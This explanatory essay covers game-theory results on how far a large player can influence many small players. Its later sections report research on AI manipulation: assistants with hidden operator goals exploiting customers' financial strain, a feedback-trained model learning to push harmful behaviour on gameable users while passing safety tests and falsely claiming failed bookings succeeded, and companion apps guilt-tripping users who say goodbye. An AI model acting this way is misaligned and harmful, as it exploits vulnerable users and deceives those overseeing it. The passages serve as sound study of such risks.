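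The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. If the large player can choose between generous and harsh separately for each of N small players, it has 2^N actions. The logarithm then grows in proportion to N, so the information per player no longer shrinks as N grows. Influence can still be small when there are many actions. If the large player can punish exactly one of a million small players in each period, it has a million actions, whose logarithm is only 13.8, and the average J_i for one period's response is at most 0.009. The real effect is much smaller if the large player chooses whom to punish at random from the recorded refusals. With about 100,000 false refusals in every period, one more recorded refusal raises a player's risk of punishment by about one in 100,000.

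The stakes must also be limited, because otherwise a tiny change in probability could still have a large effect on a player's expected payoff. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume a fixed upper limit on the range of payoffs. With a million small players and an average J_i of 0.0017, the difference between generosity and harshness would have to be about 833 points, rather than 10, before an average player gained by complying. A government that can imprison people can impose larger stakes than a shop that can withdraw a discount, but few large players can keep raising the stakes as the number of small players grows.

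### The average and the exceptions

The variance bound limits the total influence of all the small players, but the large player can distribute that total very unevenly. For example, it could be generous only if the record shows that nineteen particular people complied, and ignore what everyone else did. Each of the nineteen then has a J_i of 0.15 and a reason to comply, however large the population is. If the large player's response depends on only seven people, each has a J_i of 0.53.

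Replacing the names on the list every period does not get around the limit. If the large player announces each period's list in advance, the people on it comply and the rest refuse. If it keeps the list secret, each person has to multiply their influence by the small chance of being on it.

Whether a large player would use such a list depends on how much the people on it affect its payoff. In the running example, the compliance of nineteen people out of a million adds 0.00019 points per period to the large player's payoff, while a generous period reduces that payoff by 2 points, so it has no reason to keep to the rule. A government may have a reason if the nineteen own the country's newspapers. The convergence theorem is compatible with both cases as long as these few have negligible weight in the large player's payoff, but a model that gives newspaper owners the same weight as everybody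 else would not capture their importance.

Small players might also gain influence by acting together, as a union does. Gradwohl and colleagues proved that one can always set aside a limited number of players so that no small group among the rest has much effect. By their formula, in a population of a million with independent outcomes, at most 20,000 people need to be set aside. The outcomes of any group of up to ten others then have at most a 10% chance of shifting the probability of harshness by more than 0.1.

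Protecting every player requires a different condition. Pai and colleagues use differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect people whose data is in a database. A signal is differentially private if changing one player's action changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount γ. They proved that if ε and γ are small enough for a given discount factor, players come close to a stage-game equilibrium in every period. Their result also covers games in which each player sees a different private signal.

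If ε is 0.1 and γ is zero, no player, not even the most influential, can change the probability of any response by more than about 5 percentage points. The list of nineteen would violate this limit, since each person on the list can change the probability of harshness by 12 points. A complete list of individual records with 10% errors would violate it by far more. A small player who switches from refusing to complying makes a record of compliance nine times as likely, which corresponds to an ε of 2.2 and allows a change of up to 80 percentage points. Errors in the individual records therefore limit the average influence, but the large player can still use those records to put strong pressure on a few people.

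## Weighing population size against patience and information

The convergence theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues holds the discount factor fixed and lets N grow. This isn't enough to judge a particular case, because a very patient player may care about a tiny chance of a very long punishment. Suppose that complying lowers the chance that the large player turns harsh forever by one in 10,000. In the running example, a small player who complies gets 9 points in a generous period and nothing once the large player is permanently harsh. At a discount factor of 0.9, all later generous periods are worth 81 points, so the expected benefit of complying is 0.008 points, far less than the 1 point the small player gives up. At 0.9999, those periods are worth about 90,000 points and the expected benefit is 9 points.

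A discount factor of 0.9999 is plausible if periods are short. Someone who values next year at 95% of this year has a discount factor of 0.95 per year but 0.99986 per day. The relevant comparison is therefore between N and 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of periods a player cares about. Sugaya and Wolitzky interpret this comparison for games in which players meet in random pairs. With 1,000 players and one meeting each per day, any two players meet about once every 2.7 years. The product (1 − δ)N is the ratio of this waiting time to the time over which players discount, which is about 20 years at 5% a year.

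### A bound that holds for every player

Pai and colleagues use differential privacy, the condition from the previous section, to limit what any single player can gain from ignoring the future. If P(E) and P′(E) are the probabilities of an event E before and after one player changes its action, the condition is that

P′(E) ≥ e^(−ε) P(E) − γ

for every event, every player and every change of action.

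Now scale the payoffs so that each period's payoff lies between 0 and 1, and suppose that everyone sees the same signal. Their theorem is that in every period of an equilibrium, a player who switched to the best action for that period alone would gain at most

(δ/(1 − δ)) (ε + γ).

For the proof, let V be a player's expected average payoff from the next period on, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the signal. The current period has weight 1 − δ, and all later periods together have weight δ. A player who deviates once and then returns to its strategy therefore gains (1 − δ) times the increase in its current payoff and loses δ times the fall in the expected value of V. In equilibrium, the loss must be at least as large as the gain.

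Differential privacy limits the loss. The expected value of V is the average, over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the probability that V exceeds t. A deviation can lower the probability of any event, including V exceeding t, by at most 1 − e^(−ε) + γ, which is no more than ε + γ. The expected value of V therefore also falls by at most ε + γ. This gives (1 − δ) × gain ≤ δ(ε + γ), and dividing by 1 − δ gives the theorem.

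The theorem needs adjusting when each player sees a private signal. Play is then close to a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, in which players respond to private hints that may be related.

Suppose everyone observes the share of small players who refuse, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, regardless of N. One player changes the share by 1/N. With a million small players, this changes the probability of any event by at most 0.0000133, so we can set ε = 0 and γ = 0.0000133. At δ = 0.99, nobody can gain more than 0.13% of the payoff range by deviating. With 10,000 small players the limit is 13%, and with 1,000 it exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

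Pai and colleagues analyze competing firms that see only the market price, which depends on total output and a random shift in demand. Because the price depends on the firms' outputs only through their total, this shared shift is enough to hide one firm's output, as the heatwave hid one household's electricity use. The paper concludes that collusion may be impossible when there are many firms.

Anything computed from a differentially private signal is at least as private as the signal itself, so a large player who sees only such a signal cannot undo the limit with any rule. When signals are combined, their total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of signals. By the formula that Pai and colleagues quote, 10,000 signals with an ε of 0.001 each have a combined ε of about 0.54 with a γ of one in a million, compared with 10 by simple addition.

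The weakness of this approach is that ε and γ have to cover the most influential player. For the list of nineteen people, who can each change the chance of harshness by 12 percentage points, the bound at δ = 0.9 is 9 × 0.12, or 108% of the payoff range. It is no lower for the million others who have no influence at all. (The proof deals with one player at a time, so it still gives a good bound for somebody known not to be on the list.)

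### A bound for the average player

Sugaya and Wolitzky limit the average gain instead, using the amount of information in the signal. Let X be the list of everyone's individual outcomes in a period and Y the signal that later play can depend on. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of outcomes and signals. The channel capacity C is the largest value of I(X; Y) that any behaviour of the players could produce, given the noise. It can never exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals, but it may be much lower. A signal with two values has a capacity of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the signal shows only whether all of 100 small players have a clean record, and each record has at least a 10% chance of showing a refusal, the capacity is about 0.0003 nats, because the signal is practically always "no".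 A noisy total can take infinitely many values, yet its capacity stays limited as N grows. For the share observed with a typical error of 3 percentage points, it is at most 2.8 nats.

Let π be the lowest probability that any individual outcome can have, whatever the player does. With 10% recording errors, π is 0.1. Let ū be the range of a player's payoffs in one period. Their theorem is that in every Nash equilibrium, the average gain from deviating is at most

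√( (δ/(1 − δ)) × (C/N) ) × (√2 (1 − 2π)/π) × ū.

The gain here is what a player could add to its stage-game payoff by changing its actions if the change had no later consequences. It is an average over players and over time, with later periods discounted.

The second of the proof's three steps uses the inequality from the previous section: when outcomes are independent, the information that Y carries about each player adds up to at most C. This holds because the uncertainty about independent outcomes is the sum of the separate uncertainties, and once Y is known, the uncertainty about the whole list is at most the sum of what remains for each player. The total reduction in uncertainty is therefore at least the sum of the separate reductions.

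Before that, one has to show that a player about whom Y carries little information has little effect on Y. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the effect by the χ²-divergence,

χ² = Σ (p(y) − p′(y))² / p(y),

where p(y) and p′(y) are the probabilities of signal y before and after the player changes its action. They prove that χ² is at most 2(1 − 2π)²/π² times the information Y carries about that player's outcome. A player affects the signal only through its outcome, and no change of action can shift the probability of an outcome by more than 1 − 2π. The division by π comes from Bayes' rule, since a rare outcome can have a large effect on the signal while the signal carries little information about it. The square root of this factor is the noise constant in the theorem, which is 11.3 for 10% noise and 139 for 1% noise.

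The remaining step turns influence into incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a bound on the strength of players' incentives, and the later paper uses it in the form

gain ≤ √( (δ/(1 − δ)) χ² ) × ū,

with χ² averaged over the course of play. Replacing χ² with the information about each player, averaging over players and using the limit C on the total gives the theorem. (The average of several square roots is at most the square root of the average.)

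The proof of Pai and colleagues has δ/(1 − δ) without the square root. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain the square root with performance reviews. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 cares about roughly the next 100 periods, so a review that matters to it has to come about every 100 periods. Chance alone moves the count of good signals over that time by something like 10, so one signal decides the result of about one review in ten. With about 100 periods at stake, the incentive in each period is worth about 10. At 0.9999, the stake is 10,000 periods and one signal decides about one review in a hundred, so the incentive is worth about 100. The incentive therefore grows only tenfold when the player cares about a hundred times as many periods. The period-by-period argument allows every signal to put the entire future at risk, which cannot happen repeatedly in the same game.

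With δ = 0.99, 10% noise and C = ln 2, the theorem gives the following limits. The last column applies them to the running example, where a small player's payoff ranges from −1 to 10 and refusing always gains 1 point, so the average gain in points equals the average share who comply.

| Small players | Limit on the average gain, as a share of the payoff range | Highest average compliance |
|---|---|---|
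| 1,000 | 2.96 | no limit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094 | no limit |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0030 | 3.3% |

A gain can't exceed the whole payoff range, so the limit in the first row rules out nothing. With a million small players, the limit is 1.03 points, just above the 1 point that full compliance requires. Constant full compliance becomes impossible at about 1.06 million.

Applying the previous section's variance bound one period at a time gives a similar limit of 0.13 for a million players and δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.9999, this method gives a useless limit of 13, while the theorem gives 0.94. The theorem's advantage grows with patience but concerns only averages over the whole game. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that they do not improve on earlier results about play in any one period.

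For totals, the differential privacy approach of Pai and colleagues can give a much tighter bound. With the noisy share and a million small players whose individual outcomes also have 10% noise, it gives a bound of 0.13% of the payoff range, compared with 19% for the capacity bound. The capacity bound is more useful when the large player keeps detailed records but has few ways to respond, because it holds for any rule, including one that singles out nineteen people.

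### Where the large player fits in

Both theorems cover N players and give none of them a special role. One can count the large player as one of the N, but the average then reveals little about its conduct. Sugaya and Wolitzky show this with a seller and many buyers. A buyer gains 1 point by buying a high-quality product and loses 1 by buying a low-quality one. The seller gets 2 points multiplied by the share of buyers who buy, and loses 1 point by providing high quality. If quality is high and everyone buys, only the seller would gain by deviating, so the average gain from deviating across all N players is 1/N.

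The theorem therefore allows this outcome at any N, and an example shows that it is possible. Suppose everyone sees the seller's realized quality, which differs from the intended quality 10% of the time, and that after low quality all players may switch permanently to low quality and no purchases. With a suitable probability of switching, everyone averages 0.875 points per period as long as the discount factor is at least 0.59, whether there is one buyer or a billion. One binary signal is enough to discipline one player, but not many small players.

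For the small players, C depends on which signal is used to calculate it. The large player may have a complete list of individual records, whose capacity grows in proportion to N. But if the small players react only to the large player's public action, the records affect them only through that action, and C is at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions. This is an inference, since Sugaya and Wolitzky do not model a large player separately. If the only actions are "generous" and "harsh", C is at most 0.69. With a hundred levels of generosity, C can be as high as 4.6, and the population must be 6.6 times as large to give the same bound.

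This reading fits best when the large player responds to the latest record. If it also stores old records, one refusal can affect many later actions, a case the theorem does not cover directly. The limit from the previous section, based on the number of possible sequences of responses, still applies. Letting the small players see the records makes no difference in the running example, because only the large player's action can reward or punish them. It would matter if they could also punish one another, as villagers who share a pasture can.

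### How much auditing is enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky use random auditing to show how tight the impossibility result is. Under random auditing, each player's outcome becomes public with probability η in each period, independently of the others. With two possible outcomes, the capacity C is ηN ln 2. They prove a folk theorem for this case. If (1 − δ)N ln N / C is close enough to zero, players can sustain any payoffs that are somewhat better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium, except those very near the edge of what is feasible. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N / C is large, so the two results differ only by a factor of ln N, which is 13.8 for a million players and 20.7 for a billion.

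For auditing, this means comparing how often a player faces an audit with how far ahead the player looks. Suppose a million people act once a day and discount the future at 5% a year. If each of them faces an audit much more often than once in 17 months, cooperation is possible. If audits are much rarer than once in 20 years, cooperation is not possible. The theorems don't settle the cases in between. With a billion people, the 17-month figure falls to 11 months, so the number of audits has to grow slightly faster than the population.

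The word "much" in this comparison stands for large constants. With 10% noise, the impossibility bound falls to a tenth of the payoff range only when each person is audited, on average, about once every 170,000 years. The comparison is therefore more useful for working out how the requirement changes with N and δ than for setting an audit rate.

The proof of the folk theorem shows where ln N comes from. Sugaya and Wolitzky divide time into blocks whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − δ). During a block, each player collects credits and debits that depend only on its own audits and average zero if it behaves as agreed. The group settles them in the next block by changing what each player receives. Occasionally, a player's audits are so unusual that the next block cannot settle the balance, and cooperation then breaks down for everyone until the block ends. Leaving constants aside, the probability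 of this is e^(−η/(1 − δ)) for a given player, and at most N times that for at least one of N players. With a million players, an audit rate η of ten times 1 − δ gives a bound of 45, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, while a rate of twenty times 1 − δ gives 0.002. To keep the bound below 1, the audit rate must exceed 1 − δ by a factor of more than ln N.

The result assumes a separate signal about each player, independent of the signals about others, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether it holds without this. It also assumes that a player's possible gain from deviating stays bounded as N grows. Price competition in a market that grows with the number of firms violates this condition, because a firm that undercuts its rivals can win the entire market.

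Cooperation is also harder to sustain when some people never cooperate, whatever the incentives. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* finds that voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in large populations if some players never contribute, even when contributors can receive individual monetary rewards. This result applies when the players who never contribute do better than the population average.

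### Punishing everyone at once

Random auditing supports cooperation only if the consequences fall on the person audited. The alternative is to punish everyone when total compliance is too low. David Hume doubted that this could work in large groups. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that his own failure would mean "the abandoning of the whole project", but that a thousand people cannot reach such an agreement.

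In the running example, suppose all small players comply until the number of recorded refusals in some period reaches a threshold, after which the large player is harsh forever. Assume also that the large player keeps to this rule. A direct calculation with the best threshold gives the lowest discount factor at which complying is worthwhile:

| Small players | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 |
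| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.999999 |
| 100,000 | 1 minus about 10^(−40) |

At δ = 0.99, such a threat can keep fewer than 2,000 small players fully compliant. The general theorem excludes full compliance only when there are more than a million small players, partly because it covers every possible rule.

However, errors alone can bring the number of recorded refusals to the threshold. With 10,000 small players who all comply, the record shows about 1,000 refusals, give or take 30. If the threshold is 1,050, errors end the generosity after about 20 periods on average, so even a perfectly patient player expects only about 180 more points from it. One real refusal raises the chance of harshness by 0.28 percentage points, so the player loses half a point on average but saves a whole point by refusing. Moving the threshold further from 1,000 reduces accidents faster than it reduces the effect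 of one refusal, so the threat deters more relative to the generosity lost to errors. At the best threshold, 1,125, errors trigger harshness only about once in 45,000 periods, but one refusal changes that chance so little that it deters only an extremely patient player.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a harsher punishment does not solve this. The punishment multiplied by the chance that one player triggers it must be at least what that player gains by deviating. The punishment multiplied by the total chance that it happens cannot exceed the payoff range, because players cannot lose more than that. The first chance divided by the second must therefore stay above a fixed level. With normally distributed counts, this requires the distance between the threshold and the expected count, measured in standard deviations, to grow in proportion to √N. The probability of crossing the threshold by accident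 then falls exponentially in N, and so does one player's influence on it. The punishment must grow at the same rate, and since it can only come from future payoffs, 1/(1 − δ) must be exponentially large in N.

The theorem covers all equilibria in which everyone's future payoffs move together in fixed proportions, including those where some players gain whenever others lose. The best collective scheme chooses between two extremes, so it needs only one bit of information, and even perfect records of every individual outcome do not improve it.

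A large player that responds to everyone in the same way is usually in this position, although this is again an inference. If all small players prefer generosity and behave alike, their future payoffs rise and fall together. Even if the large player records who refused, it then has no better threat than collective punishment, unless it bases its response on the behavior of a few people.

Large groups that cooperate seem to avoid relying on threats of collective punishment. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel, organizes more than 7,000 producers, who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, it monitors each member's sales and can search a violator's sugar shack, impound the syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. They see no sign that individual producers keep to their quotas for fear of a price war. The cartel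 is only an illustration, and they suggest testing directly whether targeted sanctions work better than collective ones in large groups when information is scarce.

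## When the large player can treat each small player separately

The limits on conditional influence so far apply to a large player that has only a few responses, each of which applies to everybody at once. The Quebec cartel, however, can fine one producer and leave the other 7,000 alone. Suppose the large player in the running example can also choose "generous" or "harsh" separately for each small player. A small player gets 10 points when the large player is generous to it and 0 otherwise. The large player loses 2/N points for each small player it treats generously, so it still loses 2 points if it is generous to everybody.

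With 2^N possible combinations of treatments, the convergence theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues no longer applies. The logarithm of the number of actions, divided by N, stays at ln 2 (about 0.69) as N grows. For 10% errors and one period, the information limit therefore only bounds the average of the J_i² by 3.85, which is no restriction because J_i can never exceed 1.

Sugaya and Wolitzky remark that channel capacity naturally grows in proportion to N when there is a separate signal about each player, as in the rating systems of eBay and Airbnb. The same happens when players meet in pairs and each sees what their partner did. Patient players can then meet the necessary condition for cooperation in a group of any size. A large player with such records must also be able to respond to each person separately, so that what it knows about a person can affect how it treats them.

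### A threat aimed at one person

Suppose the large player applies the rule from the N = 1 case to each small player separately, with one harsh period after each recorded refusal. The game then splits into N two-player relationships. In each one, complying again means giving up 1 point today to gain 8 points next period, which are worth 8δ points today. The threat therefore deters refusal by any small player whose discount factor δ is at least 1/8 (0.125), however many small players there are.

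The large player must also have a reason to keep to the arrangement. It saves 2/N points by being harsh to someone who has earned generosity, but if that person then refuses forever, it loses an average of 8.2/N points in every later period. Keeping to the arrangement is worthwhile if the large player's discount factor is at least about 0.2, and this threshold again doesn't depend on N.

Other rules give different results:

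| Who gets harsh treatment, and when | Lowest discount factor that deters | How often people who comply get harsh treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for one period after each recorded refusal | 0.125 | 10% of periods |
| One person, for one period after 14% of recorded refusals, chosen at random | 0.89 | 1.4% of periods |
| One person, forever after the first recorded refusal | 0.123 | permanently, after ten periods on average |
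| A group of ten, for one period after three or more recorded refusals in the group | 0.73 | 7% of periods |
| All of 1,000 people, for one period after 100 or more recorded refusals | none is high enough | about half of all periods |

A permanent ban hardly improves on a one-period punishment. Under a ban, errors end the relationship after ten periods on average, so people have less future payoff to lose. At a discount factor of 0.9, the ban reduces a compliant person's expected payoff from 81 points to 47. With people this patient, the large player does better to punish only about one recorded refusal in seven. It can also treat people in groups of ten, because each person still has enough influence on the group's treatment to make complying worthwhile.

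### When the threat is credible

In the running example, harshness saves the large player money, so its threat is credible. But many punishments also hurt the punisher, as when a company suspends an account and loses the fees. Suppose the large player loses 3 points by being harsh rather than generous to one person for one period, and gains 0.4 points per period from that person's compliance. Even if the person always complies, errors produce a recorded refusal in one period out of ten, so the large player loses an average of 0.3 points per period by punishing, which leaves a net benefit of 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, that benefit is worth 0.9 points from the next period on. When a refusal appears, the large player would have to give up 3 points to protect 0.9, so it lets the refusal pass, and a person who understands this will refuse from the start.

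An audience can make the same threat credible. Suppose a thousand such people watch how the large player treats each of them, and all of them would stop complying if it let anyone off. The large player loses about 300 points by punishing the roughly 100 refusals recorded in a period, but it would lose 900 if everyone stopped complying. It therefore has a reason to punish each recorded refusal, even though punishing any one person would not be worthwhile without the audience. The relationships are no longer separate, because how the large player treats one person affects what the others do.

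People who can leave have less to lose from harsh treatment. Suppose a rival service can replace part of what a person loses during a harsh period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the most that a person would give up to keep generous treatment is 0.72 × (10 − w), where w is the value of the replacement. This is 7.2 points with no replacement, 3.6 with a replacement worth 5 points, and 0.72 with one worth 9 points. The last amount is less than what the person loses by complying. A comparable service may still be a poor replacement if it lacks the person's history or the person has become attached to the old one.

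If only the large player can see the record, its promise of generosity is weaker, because it can falsely claim that a compliant small player refused and so avoid being generous. Over 100 periods, errors alone lead to harsh treatment in about ten, give or take three, so a few false accusations would not stand out to the small players.

The small player also has to know that the threat exists. A shop can post its rules on the wall, but if the large player starts treating someone worse after a refusal without saying so, that person has to notice the connection before it can affect their next decision.

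### Rewards that other small players pay for

A large player may prefer to let small players reward one another, for example through tips. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* shows why this can fail even when every reward goes to a particular person. In one of its examples, each player chooses in every period whether to work for the common good and can send money to any other player, but one cent of every dollar sent is lost. Each player has a small, independent chance of being a "bad apple", who always shirks and never sends anything.

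Suppose working costs 1 point and brings the others 3 points in total, divided equally. If nearly everybody works, each person receives about 3 points, and someone who shirks and pays nobody keeps all of them. The workers can pay one another, but their payments add up to zero or slightly less, so on average they keep no more than 2. The shirker therefore does better than the average player, however the workers direct their rewards.

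The paper calls such an action "population dominant". More precisely, a player who takes it must beat the population average by at least a fixed number c times the share of players who do something else.

A rational player can then imitate a bad apple from the first day. If each of a million players has a 5% chance of being a bad apple, there will be about 50,000 of them, give or take 220, so one more would not look suspicious. Perfect records of everyone's actions don't help, because the imitator does exactly what a real bad apple does. Bad apples do better than the average player whenever a substantial share of the others work, so a rational player would gain by imitating them. In a large population, almost nobody therefore works in any equilibrium, however patient the players are.

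Involuntary fines remove the problem. If the others can take 2 points from anyone who shirks, the shirker in this example is left with 1 point, less than the average worker. Refusing to cooperate with defectors can also work when players meet in pairs and know whom they are meeting. Rational players can then cooperate with each other and defect against known bad apples. This can last if the benefits of cooperation go mainly to the partner. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. The arrangement breaks down once every bystander also gains more than 1 point, because bad apples then collect too much from other people's cooperation.

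Whether rewards can motivate a large group depends on who pays for them. *Bad apples* notes that a single principal with enough money can get a large group to work by paying each agent only if that agent works. If there are many principals instead, and each has some independent chance of never paying, both the payments and the work disappear as the numbers grow. A large player that rewards people from its own resources, as in the running example, is like the single principal. The same would hold for a company whose AI assistant gives better help to some users than to others, though this is an inference.

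### Suiting the message to the person

Software makes it easy to treat people individually, and an assistant with a memory for each user keeps a separate record of each one and responds to each separately. However, much of what people call personalization is targeting by message, which means telling each person what is likely to persuade them. Conditional influence depends instead on a person's conduct, and the theorems about pivotal players do not cover targeting by message.

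Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied targeting by message in customer-service assistants. In one case, an airline customer asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and said money was extremely tight. Without other instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, the assistant cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

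The study covered 15 models, 540 everyday decisions and 619,600 replies. For each decision, the researchers recorded which option a model preferred without instructions and then made the other option its hidden goal. The nine open models pushed that other option in 13.9% of replies without the goal and in 54.1% when told to pursue it. The rate rose to 69.3% when the instructions also offered points for success and asked the model to consider the customer's wants and fears.

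To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, the researchers paired each disclosure with its opposite. Under the plain instruction, the hidden goal increased the models' use of the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers in financial strain than for customers who said money was no problem. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. The models did this slightly less to customers who said they knew little about the subject than to those who claimed to know it well, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or financial strain in this way. The behavior is not inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

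The assistant tried to change what these customers believed about the voucher, and none of them faced a consequence for refusing. This is informational influence adapted to the individual. It would be conditional influence if the assistant gave worse offers next time to customers who had insisted on a refund, and customers came to expect this.

### Learning whom to target

In the customer-service study, an operator supplied the goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to target users from ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, which counted as a thumbs-up, and away from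 the worst-rated sixteenth, which counted as a thumbs-down.

In the most relevant setting, users talk to a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking or violence. Some users are "gameable", meaning they give high ratings when the chatbot encourages the harmful behavior. The others prefer sound advice. The chatbot has a memory note describing each user's character, for example that the person is easily convinced or makes independent decisions.

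Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving appropriate advice to the rest. A model that had to treat everyone alike would have lost ratings from the other 98% by encouraging harmful behavior. Such a small group may have been enough partly because of how examples were selected. If gameable users give the highest ratings, 2% of all conversations can make up about a third of the thumbs-up examples.

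The targeting was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a separate booking task, however, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

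Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often commercial systems target users. In the main experiment, the model also reacted to a description of the user's character, which the user could not change by behaving differently.

### Whether one model can have many policies

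A company usually trains one model with one objective and gives it to everyone. Even if such a system has only a few policies, the theorems for a bounded number of actions don't necessarily apply, because they count the combinations of treatments that people can receive. For example, the single rule "be generous to those whose own record shows compliance" involves only two kinds of treatment, but because each person's record decides which one that person gets, it can produce all 2^N combinations for N users.

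Further experiments by Williams and colleagues bear on whether a trained model can follow such a rule. In one, the memory notes for gameable users and other users differed only in the favorite color listed for the user, red or blue. The same model learned to treat the two groups differently, and learned it faster than when the notes described gullibility. In another, the two kinds of user began with identical messages and notes, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

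This last experiment comes closest to conditioning on conduct, because the model's behavior depended on what the user had just said. Half of the users were gameable. By a rough calculation, knowing whether a conversation turned harmful gives about 0.23 bits of information about the user's type, out of a possible 1 bit. This amount per user should not shrink as the number of users grows, because the model conducts each conversation separately. But the result may not hold if only 2% of users are gameable. At the same error rates, 93% of the harmful conversations would then be with users who dislike them, so training would probably make the model more cautious. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the mix of users.

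The objection is stronger for changes a model undergoes in training. If a company retrains its model on feedback from a million users and gives everyone the new version, one user's ratings have very little effect on what that user gets later. A user deciding whether to rate honestly is then in much the same position as a household whose investment is a negligible part of a national total. This would change if the company trained a small add-on to the model for each user. Williams and colleagues expect that doing so would worsen the effects they studied.

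The training objective may limit conditional influence more than the number of policies does. Carrying out a threat upsets the user now and benefits the large player only later. A model that became unhelpful after a user refused its demand would get a bad rating for that conversation, and any gain from the user's later compliance would come too late for training to count. Conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Training on short-term ratings therefore seems more likely to produce flattering or manipulative messages than threats. This is an inference, and it might not hold for a model trained to maximize how many users stay for a year.

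If a company built a threat into its model, it could be more credible than a threat from a human manager, because the model would apply the rule to every user, even when enforcing it against a particular user wasn't worth the cost. But the company could still remove the rule once it saw the total cost.

### Companion apps when a user says goodbye

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer artificial friends or partners, and most earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user is about to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and classified them by hand.

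| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

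These replies respond to the user's goodbye, not to that user's history. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the companions had only four exchanges to draw on. The apps seem to apply the same default to everyone who says goodbye.

In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. All five manipulative replies increased both figures. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained part of this effect, and anger explained part of the extra messages after the other manipulative replies, but enjoyment explained none of it. A second experiment with the "one more thing" reply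 found no difference between people who had talked for 5 minutes and those who had talked for 15, though relationships that last months could still be different.

A guilt-inducing reply could work as a punishment for leaving, but only if users expected it and stayed to avoid it. Participants in the experiments saw the reply once, without warning, so the experiments didn't test this. Users who expect the reply can also avoid it by closing the app without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye.

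To test whether these tactics might drive users away, the same researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange with a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the companion grabbed the user by the arm, and 70 after it said that it existed solely for the user. The "one more thing" reply, the tactic that held people longest, averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply. However, answers about a fictional app may not predict what real customers do. A participant in the earlier experiment posted a screenshot of one of the cruder replies on Reddit, where others compared the chatbot to possessive former partners.

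*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with people who have long-standing companions. Participants describe companions that ended every turn with another question. One user's companion would send him off to school and ask to hear in the evening how his day had gone. Such prompts may well bring people back, but they don't show that a companion treats users worse for staying away, which conditional influence would require.

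AI companions can also let users leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a multi-turn evaluation of AI companions, includes a conversation in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gives a user the receipt they asked for and doesn't try to delay them. One conversation is little evidence of how often this happens, but Flourish gave no manipulative replies in its 200 goodbyes.

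## Influence through a policy applied to everyone

The companion apps in the goodbye study seem to give much the same kind of reply to everyone who leaves. A large player that treats everybody alike can no longer threaten individuals once there are enough of them. But small players who cannot affect its conduct respond to what they expect it to do now, so the large player benefits if it can shape those expectations in its favor.

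In one version of the running example, a small player who complies gives up 1 point and gets 3 back if the large player is generous. It therefore complies if it thinks the chance of generosity is above one in three. With a binding promise to be generous, the large player would earn 8 points per period. Without one, it saves 2 points by being harsh. If the game is played once, small players who understand this refuse to comply, and the large player earns nothing.

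### How a reputation forms

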